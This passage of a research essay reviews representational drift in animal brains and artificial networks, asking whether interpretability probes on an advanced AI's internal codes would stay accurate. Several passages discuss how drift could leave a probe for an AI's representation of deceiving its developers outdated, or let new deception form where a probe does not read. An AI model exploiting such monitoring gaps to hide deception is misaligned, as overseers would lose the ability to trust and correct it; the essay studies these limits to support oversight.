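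The old weights predicted activity well on neighbouring days, but over weeks their predictions became no better than those of a model that ignored behaviour. Of the 690 cells that the researchers found on at least fifteen days, only about 7 per cent had a consistent relation to behaviour over gaps of ten to twenty days. The mice chose almost perfectly on the first few trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the task overnight and learning it again.

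A model like this can correct only for measured behaviour. Yuan and colleagues point out that an animal's head tilt or whisking may change while its position on a track looks the same, and that accounting for running speed and pupil size reduces the apparent drift in several cortical areas. To see how much apparent drift an unmeasured habit could produce, they used gaze records from their fourteen volunteers to darken the parts of each picture that a volunteer had not looked at in a given session. They then fed the pictures to CORnet-S, an artificial vision network with four stages modelled on areas of the primate visual system. The network's weights were fixed, but its activations at all four stages differed more the further apart two sessions were.

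The experiment shows that changes in gaze could produce something that looks like drift, but not how much of the drift in real brains they do produce. It involved no neural recordings, and the trend it relied on was tiny, with the time between sessions explaining about 0.1 per cent of the variance in where people looked. Yuan and colleagues present their account as an addition to drift that arises within the brain. Their network also shows that a frozen model could be misread, because someone who saw only its activations might have concluded that it was still learning.

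The opposite approach is to hold the inputs as steady as possible. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports an experiment on mice in a virtual-reality system that let the experimenters control several senses at once. The place cells drifted even when the surroundings and the behaviour were highly reproducible, and differences in either had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. A small effect might have escaped detection, but unnoticed variation seems unlikely to account for most of the drift in the hippocampus. Yuan's explanation seems more plausible in the visual cortex, where the eyes determine the input directly and drift appears mainly with pictures and films that reward exploration.

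Some animals may also still be learning while they are recorded. Chen's mice went from about 51 per cent correct decisions in their first session in one maze to 97 per cent in their last, so some of the change in their neurons' activity counts as learning. Rubin and colleagues reduced this problem by training their mice for 8 to 11 days before recording, until the mice had run at least 60 laps in each of two environments on two days in a row.

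### Elapsed time and repeated experience

In most of these experiments the animal repeats the task at regular intervals, so the effect of time passing is mixed up with that of practice. A crude model makes the problem clear. Let the drift after t days, n of which include the task, be

D = a·t + b·n

where a is the drift from one day's passing and b the extra drift from one day's experience. If the animal does the task daily, n equals t, and the experimenter can measure only the sum a + b. Separating the two requires animals that do the task more or less often over the same number of days.

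In the hippocampus, b seems to be positive. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work by Khatib and colleagues in which returning animals regularly to the same environment sped up drift, although time alone also causes some drift. In 2023, Geva and colleagues concluded that time and experience affect distinct aspects of hippocampal drift. If so, a single number D is too simple even as a summary.

In the piriform cortex, b is negative. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, and responses to odours they smelled every eighth day drifted by 0.9. With these figures, the formula gives a ≈ 1.0 degree per day and b ≈ −0.6 degrees per day of exposure. When Schoonover and colleagues stopped the daily exposure after sixteen days, responses to the familiar odours began to drift at 1.0 degree a day, like those to unfamiliar odours.

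It is unclear why repetition would speed up drift in one region and slow it in another. The hippocampus may record each visit as a separate event, as Rubin's results suggested, while the piriform cortex may keep refreshing one record. Studies of the hippocampus also conflict with one another. Chen and colleagues cite several in which CA1 became more stable from day to day as an environment grew familiar. These findings are compatible if each visit adds some drift but later visits add less than early ones.

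Other experiences also affect drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite an experiment by Elyasaf and colleagues in which visits to new environments slowed the drift of a familiar environment's representation, the reverse of what some theory would predict. When two of Driscoll's mice learned new cues, their neurons changed somewhat faster within a session, but the day-to-day rate of change stayed about the same. These results are mildly encouraging for a system that learns continually, because learning something new did not speed up the loss of the old code in either experiment. However, two mice are a very small sample, and neither experiment involved learning on the scale of a working AGI.

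A neuron's past activity also predicts how stable it will be. Chen and colleagues found that a place field was more likely to be active in the next session if it had already been active. In the parietal cortex, a neuron's relation to behaviour was more likely to continue if it had lasted two or more days in a row than if it had lasted only one. In the virtual-reality experiment, the best predictor of drift was excitability, or how readily a cell fires, and more excitable cells drifted less. The earlier recordings on the track found no link between how active a cell was and how often it came back, perhaps because their calcium protein missed many spikes. If artificial units behaved similarly, interpreters could estimate which labels would become inaccurate first and re-check those.

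### Codes that hold still

Bats are the most striking exception to drift in the hippocampus. Neurons in the bat's CA1 can map a flight path stably for days and weeks when the animal flies the same route in a familiar place, according to work that Franco and Goard cite. In the virtual-reality experiment, representations drifted even in mice with highly reproducible behaviour, which counts against the explanation that bats are more stable because they repeat their movements more exactly. The species may differ, or flying a fixed route may require something that running a track does not, but nobody has settled which.

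Neurons that respond to faces hardly drift. The Transmitter describes a 2014 study in monkeys in which these neurons kept the same responses for up to a year, longer than in any of the mouse experiments above. Faces are also far more complex than the direction of a stripe, so the study shows that a code for something abstract can last.

Results from the motor cortex mostly point to stability. The Transmitter cites 2022 findings that cells in the rat motor cortex stay stable over long periods. Franco and Goard describe considerable stability for learned movements, although some neurons are highly unstable. In a 2017 review, Driscoll and colleagues called the subject controversial because some groups had seen subtle shifts in tuning over days.

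The evidence from birdsong is less clear. A zebra finch sings one song with very little variation, and neurons in a brain region called HVC fire at precise moments in the song. Rule and colleagues used birdsong as an example of stable neurons, but Driscoll and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found a mixture of stable and changing features in HVC. Van der Veldt and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to when researchers record, because drift can appear when the bird practises alone and after sleep but is minimal when it gives a polished performance.

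Small samples can also exaggerate stability. Before the track experiment, studies of place cells had usually followed a few dozen cells or fewer, mostly for a week or less, and had stressed how stable the fields were. The cells they could follow did have stable fields, but there were too few of them to reveal the turnover in the rest of the population.

### The pattern across regions

Van der Veldt and colleagues sorted the published studies by brain region. Drift was greatest in the hippocampus and pronounced in association cortex, which includes areas such as the parietal cortex that combine information from several sources. It was slower in early sensory areas and in regions that produce movement. They call this a broad summary, since some studies found both drift and stability depending on the task.

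The piriform cortex fits the pattern badly, because it drifts despite lying only a few connections from the nose. The olfactory bulb, which feeds it, fits the pattern. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses to odours there over months. According to *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, one proposed explanation is that the piriform cortex is more like an association area. This explanation has some independent support, since synapses in the piriform cortex change in much the same way as those in CA1. But if scientists reclassify a region because it drifts, its drift can no longer count as evidence that association areas drift more.

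Distance from the senses is also a poor predictor of drift on its own. The lateral septum receives signals from the hippocampus but has a more stable code. Even neighbouring parts of the hippocampus differ. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reviews recordings over about two days in which firing rates changed most in CA2, less in CA1 and least in CA3. Dong, Madar and Sheffield (2021), in *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience*, likewise found that place fields in new environments were steadier from day to day in CA3 than in CA1.

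Different information in the same neurons can drift at different rates too. Franco and Goard imaged 4,701 neurons over five consecutive days in the retrosplenial cortex, an association area involved in navigation. Their six mice learned which way to turn a joystick in each of two virtual mazes. Classifiers trained on the first day lost less accuracy in decoding which maze the mouse was in, or whether it received a reward, than in decoding which way it chose to turn. Activity was also more stable on correct trials than on incorrect ones. A decoder trained on old recordings of this region would therefore be least reliable for the animal's choices and errors, which are probably what an overseer would most want to read.

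Comparing drift across brain regions is risky because researchers have rarely recorded them under the same conditions. The piriform figures come from mice passively smelling odors, the parietal figures from mice doing a task in a maze, and the face cell figures from monkeys. Researchers also report drift in different units, such as overlapping cells, angles and decoder accuracy, which can't be converted into one another. Driscoll and colleagues called for direct comparisons between regions for this reason.

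With that caution, the recordings suggest that a brain-like world model's codes would probably drift most for entries that tie a cue to an action, or a place to what happened there. These entries resemble what the parietal cortex and the hippocampus encode. Codes for simple features of the input and well-practised outputs would probably drift least. If the face cells are typical, codes for long-established concepts might also be stable, however abstract the concepts are. That possibility qualifies Rule and colleagues' argument that neurons far from the senses and muscles are freest to reorganise.

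But a brain region is not an entry in a world model, and an artificial system may not divide its work as a mouse does. The experiments also tracked things that an experimenter could set or check, such as a mouse's position or the odour in front of it. None followed a code for a long-range plan or an intention to deceive, so we can't tell from them how long a label for either would stay accurate.

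## Why learning networks drift, and whether an artificial one must

A network's code can drift only if another code would work as well, and in most networks many would. In the two-layer linear network from earlier, any invertible matrix Q can transform the hidden activity without changing the outputs, if the second layer's weights undo the transformation. A training loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for all these versions.

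Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which rules out some of the versions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows that under the common penalty on the sum of squared weights, Q can only rotate or reflect the code. One network simulated in the paper had ten inputs, twenty hidden units and ten outputs, so it had 400 weights. By the paper's formula, these weights could still move in 145 independent directions without making the network any worse.

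Small random changes can carry a code a long way in these free directions. As an illustration, suppose that each update turns the code by 0.5 degrees in a plane, clockwise or anticlockwise at random. Most of the turns cancel, so the typical rotation after T updates is

0.5° × √T

or 5 degrees after 100 updates and 50 degrees after 10,000. A probe that measured activity along the original direction would by then pick up about 64 per cent of its old signal, since cos 50° ≈ 0.64. Changes that harm performance don't build up in this way, because further training reverses them.

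Theories of drift differ over where the random changes come from, and over whether they are entirely random.

### Noise from learning itself

Learning can cause drift without any other source of noise. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov trained their network to reproduce its input by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks. After each example, this method adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error on that example. Even after the network has reached its best average performance, each example still moves the weights slightly, in a direction that depends on the example. The equally good weight settings are like the floor of a valley. An example pushes the weights a short way up the side, and later examples bring them back down to a slightly different point on the floor.

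For random inputs, they derived the rate of this drift:

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ)

Here η is the learning rate, γ the strength of the weight penalty and n the number of inputs. D is half the mean squared angle, in radians, by which a representation turns per update.

This drift can be very slow. With the settings from one of their simulations (η = 0.005, γ = 0.04 and n = 10), the formula implies that a typical turn of ten degrees takes nearly 7 billion updates. A learning rate ten times higher would reduce that to about 7 million. With no weight penalty the drift vanishes, because this network could then reproduce every example perfectly and would have no error left to learn from. So learning noise is enough to cause drift in principle, but whether the drift is noticeable depends heavily on how the network learns.

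Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also presented one input more often than the others, and its representation drifted more slowly. When it made up half of all examples, its value of D was, by their approximation, a little under half that of the others. This agrees with the piriform recordings, in which the representations of odours that mice smelled every day drifted more slowly than those of other odours. If the pattern held in an AGI, it would make safety researchers' work harder, because a well-behaved system would seldom use its representation of deceiving its developers, and that representation might therefore be among the faster to drift.

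### Inputs that the network ignores

A network can also drift because of input it has learned to ignore. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) starts with Oja's rule, a simple learning rule under which a layer comes to represent the most variable parts of its input and suppress the rest. Once the layer has settled, each example changes the weights in proportion to the product of the part of the input that the layer represents and the part that it suppresses, so the weights don't change if either part is absent.

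Suppose a layer represents a mouse's position and ignores a light that flickers at random. On any one lap, the light will flash while the mouse is at some particular spot. The learning rule adjusts the weights as if the flash and the spot were related, and later laps undo the error but leave the code slightly rotated.

Pashakhanloo found the same effect in four types of network with different learning rules. In two of them the drift rate was approximately

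D ≈ η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

where m is the number of dimensions the layer represents, n − m is the number it ignores, and λ is the variance of each ignored dimension, on a scale where the represented ones have variance 1. More distraction means faster drift. Pashakhanloo checked this on images of handwritten digits, which he first reduced to 20 dimensions. As he let the networks represent more of the 20, drift rose at first, because a larger code has more room to rotate. It then fell, and reached zero when the networks represented all 20 and had nothing left to ignore.

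His theory covers only linear networks, but he also simulated a nonlinear one trained to output a position on a ring while receiving several irrelevant noisy inputs. Its hidden units developed something like place fields, which moved as training continued, although the similarities between its representations of different positions stayed stable. Noisier irrelevant inputs made the code drift faster.

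This cause may matter more outside the laboratory than the small simulations suggest, because an AI that learned from cameras or web pages would ignore nearly everything it took in. Pashakhanloo speculates that the same effect may help explain why neurons in the mouse visual cortex drift more with complex natural scenes than with simple stimuli, since complex scenes contain more that the animal doesn't need.

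### A slow bias towards sparser codes

Drift may also have a preferred direction. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) trained an artificial network to predict a simulated agent's next view from its current one as it moved along a corridor. Many hidden units became tuned to position, much like place cells. The researchers added random noise to every weight update and kept training long after the error had levelled off. Performance did not suffer, but the share of units that were ever active slowly fell, and those that remained carried more information about position.

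They explain this with a toy network that has two weights, x and y, and an error of (xy)². The error is zero wherever y = 0, so these points form the floor of a valley, whose sides are steeper where x is large. Say that x is 10 and noise moves y to 0.01 or −0.01. The slope of the error then pushes y back towards zero with a strength of 2 and x towards zero with a strength of 0.002. The push on y reverses when the noise does, so it averages out, but the push on x is always in the same direction and adds up. Over many updates, the weights slide towards the flat part of the valley, though far more slowly than they return to its floor. In the corridor network, small disturbances don't affect a silent unit, so the flattest solutions have few active units.

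Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise, and nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow, directed change. Ordinary gradient descent without noise produced no change once the network had learned the task, but Adam and RMSprop, two widely used training methods, produced the slow change even without added noise.

The directed movement eventually ends, leaving an undirected random walk. Ratzon and colleagues argue that most experiments have recorded only this last stage, because experimenters usually let animals become familiar with a place before recording. In four datasets from the hippocampal area CA1, where the animals were newer to their surroundings, the number of active cells or place cells fell over time and the remaining cells became more informative. Neither trend appeared in a dataset from mice that had been familiarised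 for six to nine days. The datasets also differed in species, arena and recording method, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

If an AI behaved like these networks, a map made soon after it learned a task would lose entries as units fell silent, so interpreters might do better to wait until the code settled. But Ratzon and colleagues point out that natural environments keep changing, so the directed stage might never end.

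### Synapses, excitability and upstream circuits

Brains have sources of noise that ordinary software lacks, because synapses form, disappear and change strength even when the animal is learning nothing. Shanshan Qin and colleagues modelled this in 2023 by adding noise to the synapses of a one-layer network with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and anti-Hebbian learning, which weakens them. The network moved at random among equally good solutions.

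An experiment on mice points to the same cause. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (Bauer et al., 2024) found that the preferred angles of neurons that respond to edges drifted over weeks. When mice wore goggles that limited what they saw to a narrow range of angles, the drift changed direction but not size. In the paper's network model of these results, most of the drift came from unstable synapses, and Hebbian learning from normal visual experience limited it.

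Some such check seems necessary. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that turnover alone would gradually return learned weights to their starting state, causing forgetting. They conclude that turnover can contribute to drift but can't be the only cause. Excitability is the other biological source they accept, based on work by Haimerl and Machens.

Researchers may be able to distinguish these causes by the shape of the drift. In Pashakhanloo's models, random noise on the synapses turns the code equally fast in every direction, while learning noise generally favours some directions. In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) injected several types of noise into image-recognition networks and compared the resulting drift with recordings from the mouse visual cortex. Node dropout, a training technique that temporarily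 switches off randomly chosen units, produced the closest match. This is only a hint about the cause of drift in the brain, because different mechanisms could produce similar drift.

These accounts all treat drift as something that happens to a population of neurons. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, tested whether another part of the circuit drives it. The dentate gyrus lies upstream of CA1, and neuroscientists think its granule cells help an animal tell similar experiences apart. Inhibiting these cells while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments markedly reduced drift in CA1. An earlier report of the work, *Complementary regulation of memory flexibility and stabilization by dentate gyrus granule cells*, says that the inhibition had no such effect in new environments, where inhibiting a different type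 of dentate cell made the maps less stable.

Using the same manipulation, GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes, whereas a steady random walk would accumulate throughout each one. They conclude that the circuit uses drift to give repeated experiences distinct representations. This fits the finding by Rubin and colleagues that the day of a recording can be identified from the set of active cells. It also weakens the idea that drift in the hippocampus is merely wear and tear, though unstable synapses could still be the main cause elsewhere, such as in the visual cortex.

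### Which causes would carry over to software

A weight in a computer's memory keeps its value until a program changes it. Software therefore has no automatic counterpart to synaptic turnover or changes in excitability, and an artificial network that has stopped learning will not drift.

However, developers might deliberately bring turnover back to keep networks able to learn. Networks that train on many tasks in a row gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. One explanation is that their weights move too far from their random starting values. Proposed remedies include resetting some weights, pulling all of them back towards such values and adding noise. Van der Veldt and colleagues compare these remedies to synaptic turnover and expect them to cause brain-like drift when combined with a method that prevents forgetting. If they are right, using these remedies to keep an AI learning for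 years could also introduce one of the brain's main sources of drift.

The dentate gyrus result would apply to a brain-like AGI only if its designers copied the mechanism. Such an AGI might well need some way to keep similar episodes apart, but a programmer could attach a date to each memory instead.

Any artificial system that updates its weights while in use would also have learning noise, but developers could reduce it. In the formulas above, drift per update is proportional to the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate would cut it to an eighth. If the system then needed twice as many updates to learn the same thing, its total drift, measured by mean squared angle, would still fall to a quarter. The same holds for drift caused by irrelevant inputs.

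Interference from new learning is harder to avoid. In a 2025 paper, Devalle and colleagues describe drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage. When many memories share the same connections, storing a new memory alters some of the connections that old ones rely on. Van der Veldt and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. If the new material goes entirely into directions that the old codes don't use, nothing needs repair. Otherwise it disturbs the old codes, and the system has to keep relearning them to prevent forgetting. A relearned code only has to work as well as the old one, so the two can differ.

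This cause of drift comes from learning itself, so it would probably affect an AGI on any hardware. It also matters most for interpretation, because the reason to let an AGI learn online is so that it can learn new things.

### Networks that learn one task after another

Yikai Si and Shanshan Qin tested how much of this drift depends on the way a network avoids forgetting. For *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, they trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with four main stages, on 20 tasks in sequence. In each task it had to sort pictures into five new categories. After every task they showed the network the same pictures from the first task, which it had never trained on, and compared its activations with earlier ones. They trained ten networks under each of four rules:

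- Naive training uses only the current task and does nothing to prevent forgetting.
- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Learning without forgetting keeps a copy of the network from before each new task and trains the new version to give similar outputs to the copy's on the new pictures.
- Replay mixes stored pictures from earlier tasks (300 per category) into the training for the new one.

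With naive training, the network learned each task but quickly lost the earlier ones, so the change in its activations counts as forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation kept the activations almost fixed, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Replay gave the best overall retention, and the activations drifted steadily, as described earlier. Learning without Forgetting fell between the extremes in both retention and drift.

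The order makes sense in view of what each rule holds fixed. Replay requires only that the network still give the right answers to the stored pictures. If an early layer changes its code, rehearsal lets the later layers adjust to it. Elastic weight consolidation penalises the weight changes themselves, even those that would leave every answer correct. Its training objective is

new-task error + (λ/2) Σ F_k(θ_k − θ*_k)²

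where θ_k is a weight, θ*_k its value after an earlier task, F_k an estimate of how much that task depended on it, and λ the strength of the penalty. Si and Qin kept a separate penalty for every earlier task, so by the twentieth task nineteen penalties were holding the weights in place.

Under replay, much of the structure survived. Si and Qin scored how well the network preserved the pattern of similarities among the test pictures, with 1 meaning perfectly. For the three later stages of the network, the score was between 0.87 and 0.97 from one task to the next, and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after nineteen further tasks. Of these three, the deeper stages were less stable. The earliest stage was a puzzling exception, since its score was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring tasks and varied greatly from one trained network to another.

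Si and Qin repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another so that its activity unfolds over time. It had 256 hidden units and learned 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition, such as remembering a direction over a delay. With replay, accuracy on old tasks was almost always at least 95 per cent, but the correlation between the network's activity on the same task at the greatest separation, seventeen tasks apart, was only 0.59. The correlation was highest for the units' average activity, at about 0.63, and fell to about 0.43 for the time course of individual units. A label for when a unit was active would therefore have become inaccurate faster than one for how active it was overall.

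These networks drifted without simulating unstable synapses, which shows that software can drift through learning alone. The experiments don't establish a typical rate of drift for artificial networks. Si and Qin did not match the methods for how well they retained old tasks or learned new ones, and a weaker penalty on weight changes might have let the network both learn and drift more. Neither elastic weight consolidation nor learning without forgetting worked reliably enough in the recurrent network to compare their effects on drift, so the ranking of methods is based on the image networks. Those networks were also given the task each test picture belonged to, which made the problem easier than it would be for an AI in real use.

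### What it costs to hold a code still

If drift makes an AI hard to interpret, developers could try to suppress it directly. Si and Qin did this in their image networks. They stored the activations that some first-task pictures had produced in the last two stages of the network, then trained it using replay plus a penalty for departing from those activations. As they strengthened the penalty, drift fell and accuracy on the first task held steady, but the network became worse at learning new tasks.

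This drawback is notable because they anchored the code for only one task in twenty. An overseer who wanted to keep every label valid would have to anchor far more. Byrnes's objection about competition would then apply in a different form. A firm that anchored its AGI's codes would never have to pause it for re-analysis, but it might still fall behind a rival whose AGI learned more freely.

Developers can instead freeze the part of a network that learned a task and train separate parts for new tasks. The old representations then can't change, but the network has to either grow or divide a fixed capacity among tasks, and the frozen parts can no longer improve.

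They can also confine updates to directions that old tasks don't use. If a change ΔW to a layer's weights W satisfies

ΔW · x = 0

for every old input x to that layer, then (W + ΔW)x = Wx and the old code stays exactly where it was. However, each task uses up some of the available directions. In a layer with 500 inputs, if every task needed 20 directions that no other task used, there would be none left after 25 tasks. Tasks that overlap would use them up more slowly, but the network still couldn't revise what it had learned in the shared directions.

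A looser version protects only the network's outputs on old tasks, so the hidden code can still change. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work by Anthes and colleagues in which internal responses to earlier tasks changed under such a method while performance stayed stable. They therefore class confined updates, like replay, as compatible with drift, and only weight penalties and task-specific parts as opposed to it. A developer who chose a method because it prevented forgetting could still end up with outdated probes.

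Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is a by-product of balancing stability and plasticity. Methods such as replay allow drift, but they don't work because of it. Si and Qin's anchoring experiment is compatible with this view, though it might seem to show that drift helps a network learn. They acknowledge that their penalty changes the training problem and may restrict useful changes along with useless ones, and that another form of anchoring might suppress drift with less harm to learning. To test whether drift itself helps, they propose experiments that vary drift while holding constant how much the network retains, how well it learns and how far its weights move.

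If drift is a by-product, an overseer might not need to stop all of it. Si and Qin penalised any movement of the stored activations, including rotations that would not have hurt performance on the task. A linear probe reads only one direction in a layer's activity, so developers could in principle penalise only changes in the probe's readings on stored examples and let the rest of the activity change. That should restrict learning much less, but Si and Qin did not test it. This narrower penalty would also protect the probe only on examples like the stored ones, and a system that kept learning might come to represent a new kind of deception somewhere the probe does not read.

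## Whether a drifting code can be followed

Suppose a network represents two concepts, A and B, as activity at +1 and −1 on one axis, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shifts the activity in every direction. A decoder answers "A" whenever the activity is above zero on this axis. It makes a mistake only when noise pushes the activity more than two standard deviations the wrong way, so it is right 97.7 per cent of the time.

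Now let the whole code turn through an angle θ while the decoder stays as it was. On the old axis the concepts sit at +cos θ and −cos θ, and the decoder's accuracy is

Φ(2 cos θ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. After a turn of 60 degrees the decoder is right 84.1 per cent of the time, and after 90 degrees 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. After 180 degrees it is right only 2.3 per cent of the time, because A and B have changed places. The network has lost no information at any of these angles. A decoder that read along the new axis would still be right 97.7 per cent of the time.

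### Realignment with reference inputs

Researchers can find the new axis by giving the network the same reference inputs before and after the change. They put the earlier activity in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the later activity in a matrix Y. They then look for the orthogonal matrix Q that brings YQ as close as possible to X. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the code but can't stretch it. Statisticians call this the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits the product YᵀX into

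YᵀX = UΣVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. The best Q is then

Q = UVᵀ

In the example, a turn of 60 degrees takes A from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87) and B to the opposite point. Multiplying by Q brings both back, and the old decoder is again right 97.7 per cent of the time. The researchers need to know that each input is the same as before, but not what it means.

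These two references lie on a single line, so a rotation and a mirror image return them to their original positions equally well. Because reference inputs only repair the directions they cover, another decoder that reads a different pair of concepts on the perpendicular axis might now get nearly every answer backwards.

Noise is a bigger problem when there are many units. With two units, and the old axis known exactly, ten recordings of each concept would locate the new axis to within about 6 degrees and restore almost the full 97.7 per cent accuracy. With 500 units, noise can tilt the estimate in 499 wrong directions. An estimate from ten recordings of each concept would then typically be off by 68 degrees, giving an accuracy of about 77 per cent, and it would take a thousand recordings of each to reach 97.4 per cent. But if researchers knew ten dimensions that contained the whole code,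 ten recordings of each concept would give about 97.1 per cent even with 500 units. This is one reason neuroscientists usually reduce their recordings to a few dimensions before aligning them.

### Whether real codes turn

The best-known evidence comes from the motor cortex of monkeys. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) looked for a feature of cortical activity that stays as constant as a well-learned movement. They studied the path that the population's activity takes through a few dimensions while the animal moves, and found that paths from different days matched once aligned. According to *From monkeys to humans*, the aligned signals keep a remarkably stable relation to behaviour over months and even years.

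This is good evidence that structure survives, but weaker evidence for a rotation. Gallego and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of signals on two days that correlate best with each other. This method can stretch and skew a code as well as rotate it. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports that it can also match signals from different monkeys that reached for the same eight targets with very similar hand movements. The monkeys share no neurons, so some of what the method finds must come from their shared movement. An interpreter could perhaps carry labels over even between two separate systems, but the method might work much less well when the two recordings come from different behaviour.

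Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tested directly for a rotation. They imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex over 47 days, while six mice walked around a figure-8 maze. The population's response to a given spot in the maze had a correlation of 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and only 0.12 between the most distant ones. They also divided the maze into 36 positions and measured how similar the activity at each position was to the activity at every other. These similarities hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.97 between neighbouring sessions and 0.94 between the most distant. Aligning pairs of sessions with the Procrustes method raised the average correlation between the responses from 0.33 to 0.98.

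The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Peters and colleagues fitted each rotation to the same 36 averages they used to score it. A rotation among hundreds or thousands of neurons has many free parameters with which to fit 36 points. Even in shuffled data, alignment produced a correlation of 0.50, which is higher than the real sessions had before alignment. A harder test would be to fit the rotation on some positions and use it to predict the rest.

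The tables of similarities are better evidence because they involve no fitting. But some of their agreement may be trivial, since nearby positions have similar activity in almost any map of a maze, and the shuffled comparison removes that pattern. The similarities also stayed much the same after the tenth session, when the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right, so someone who checked only the similarities could have missed that the mice now had reason to expect something different.

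The four regions also seemed to drift together. When one region changed more than expected between two sessions, the others usually did too. If the parts of an AI behaved like this, a check on one part could show when the others needed realignment. But Peters and colleagues acknowledge that variation in recording quality could produce the same pattern.

Theory gives some reason to expect rotations. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes the drift in Qin and colleagues' model as a coordinated rotation of the whole code.

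### How much of the drift a fixed decoder can withstand

Drift does not affect a decoder if it stays out of the directions the decoder reads. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the recordings from the virtual T-maze to measure how much of the drift does so. It used linear decoders, which add up the neurons' activities with a fixed weight for each, to estimate the mouse's position, speed and heading. Decoders trained and tested on the same day estimated position with an average error of about 47 centimetres in a maze 4.5 metres long, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance. The decoders became less accurate as the gap between training and testing grew.

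The researchers then trained one decoder on all the days together, seven to ten sessions over one to two weeks. It worked fairly well on every day, though significantly worse than decoders trained on each day alone. It also did better than it would have if the code had drifted at random, so the drift must have some structure. For three of the four mice, they reproduced this result by confining the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, around a fifth of the total.

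The researchers could find this durable decoder only because they already had the recordings from the later days, which limits its use for making a lasting map. It was hard to predict which neurons would stay informative. At most 1 per cent of them ranked among the most informative tenth on every day, and a neuron's past reliability did not guarantee that it would stay reliable.

Some of the drift was also harmful. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment, the drift scored 0.15 for alignment with the directions that encode the mouse's progress through the maze. Random drift would rarely score above about 0.07. The earlier estimate that only d/N of the drift is harmful is therefore too low for this region. The drift aligned more closely, at 0.36, with the directions in which the activity already varied from trial to trial. Rule and colleagues conclude that redundancy can absorb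 much of the drift for a few days, but that any decoder with fixed weights will eventually fail.

### Changes that no rotation can undo

An old decoder's score can't show whether a code has turned or lost information. If the two concepts in the example stay on their axis but move closer together, to +0.5 and −0.5, the old decoder is right 84.1 per cent of the time. Its score is the same after a turn of 60 degrees, but rotating the decoder would help only in the case of the turn.

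In the piriform cortex, old decoders fell to near chance, which on its own would be consistent with the code rotating by 90 degrees. But the relations among the odour representations also changed, and a rotation would have largely preserved those relations. This is evidence against a rotation, though the odours may have shared little structure to begin with.

Franco and Goard's decoders for the maze and for the mouse's choice lost accuracy at different rates, which is consistent with a rotation. A rotation within one plane leaves every axis perpendicular to that plane unchanged. In the example, the old decoder for a third concept on such an axis would still work, while those for A and B would fail.

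Much of the drift in single neurons consists of some cells falling silent while others take over. This can still be an orthogonal transformation, since swapping the roles of two neurons is a reflection. But if the replacements are outside the recorded sample, the recorded neurons have lost the signal and realignment can't recover it. Artificial networks avoid this problem because researchers can record every unit.

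The geometry of an artificial network can change too. In Si and Qin's image networks, replay only partly preserved the similarities among the first task's pictures, which a pure rotation would have kept almost intact. A realigned map of that task would therefore have fitted imperfectly. A single rotation also can't describe the change in networks whose units gradually fall silent, like those that Ratzon and colleagues trained.

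Eppler and colleagues suspect that brains must actively maintain the geometry of their activity, because random changes in synapses would otherwise make the overlap between any two patterns drift. They propose that the brain restores these overlaps by continuing to learn the regularities of its surroundings, even when nothing new happens. They also cite an experiment in which the structure recovered after researchers destroyed individual neurons. If they are right, the outside world acts as a fixed frame of reference for that geometry.

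### Decoders that retune themselves

Instead of waiting for a decoder to fail, researchers can correct it a little at a time. Rule and colleagues tried this on the T-maze recordings with a simple learning rule. At each moment the decoder estimates a quantity x, such as the mouse's position, from the neurons' activities z using weights w. It then compares its estimate with the true value and adjusts the weights:

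w ← w + η(x − w · z)z

The decoder kept up with the drift by changing its weights by about 10 per cent a day. In simulations with random drift, it needed to change them by 93 per cent a day to do as well. A decoder with more inputs would need even less adjustment. With 1,238 cells pooled from several mice, less than 4 per cent a day was enough.

The rule needs the true value of x. In 2022, Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary proposed a "self-healing code" that does not need it. In their proposal, neurons downstream of a drifting population combine Hebbian learning with homeostasis, which keeps a neuron's overall activity in its usual range.

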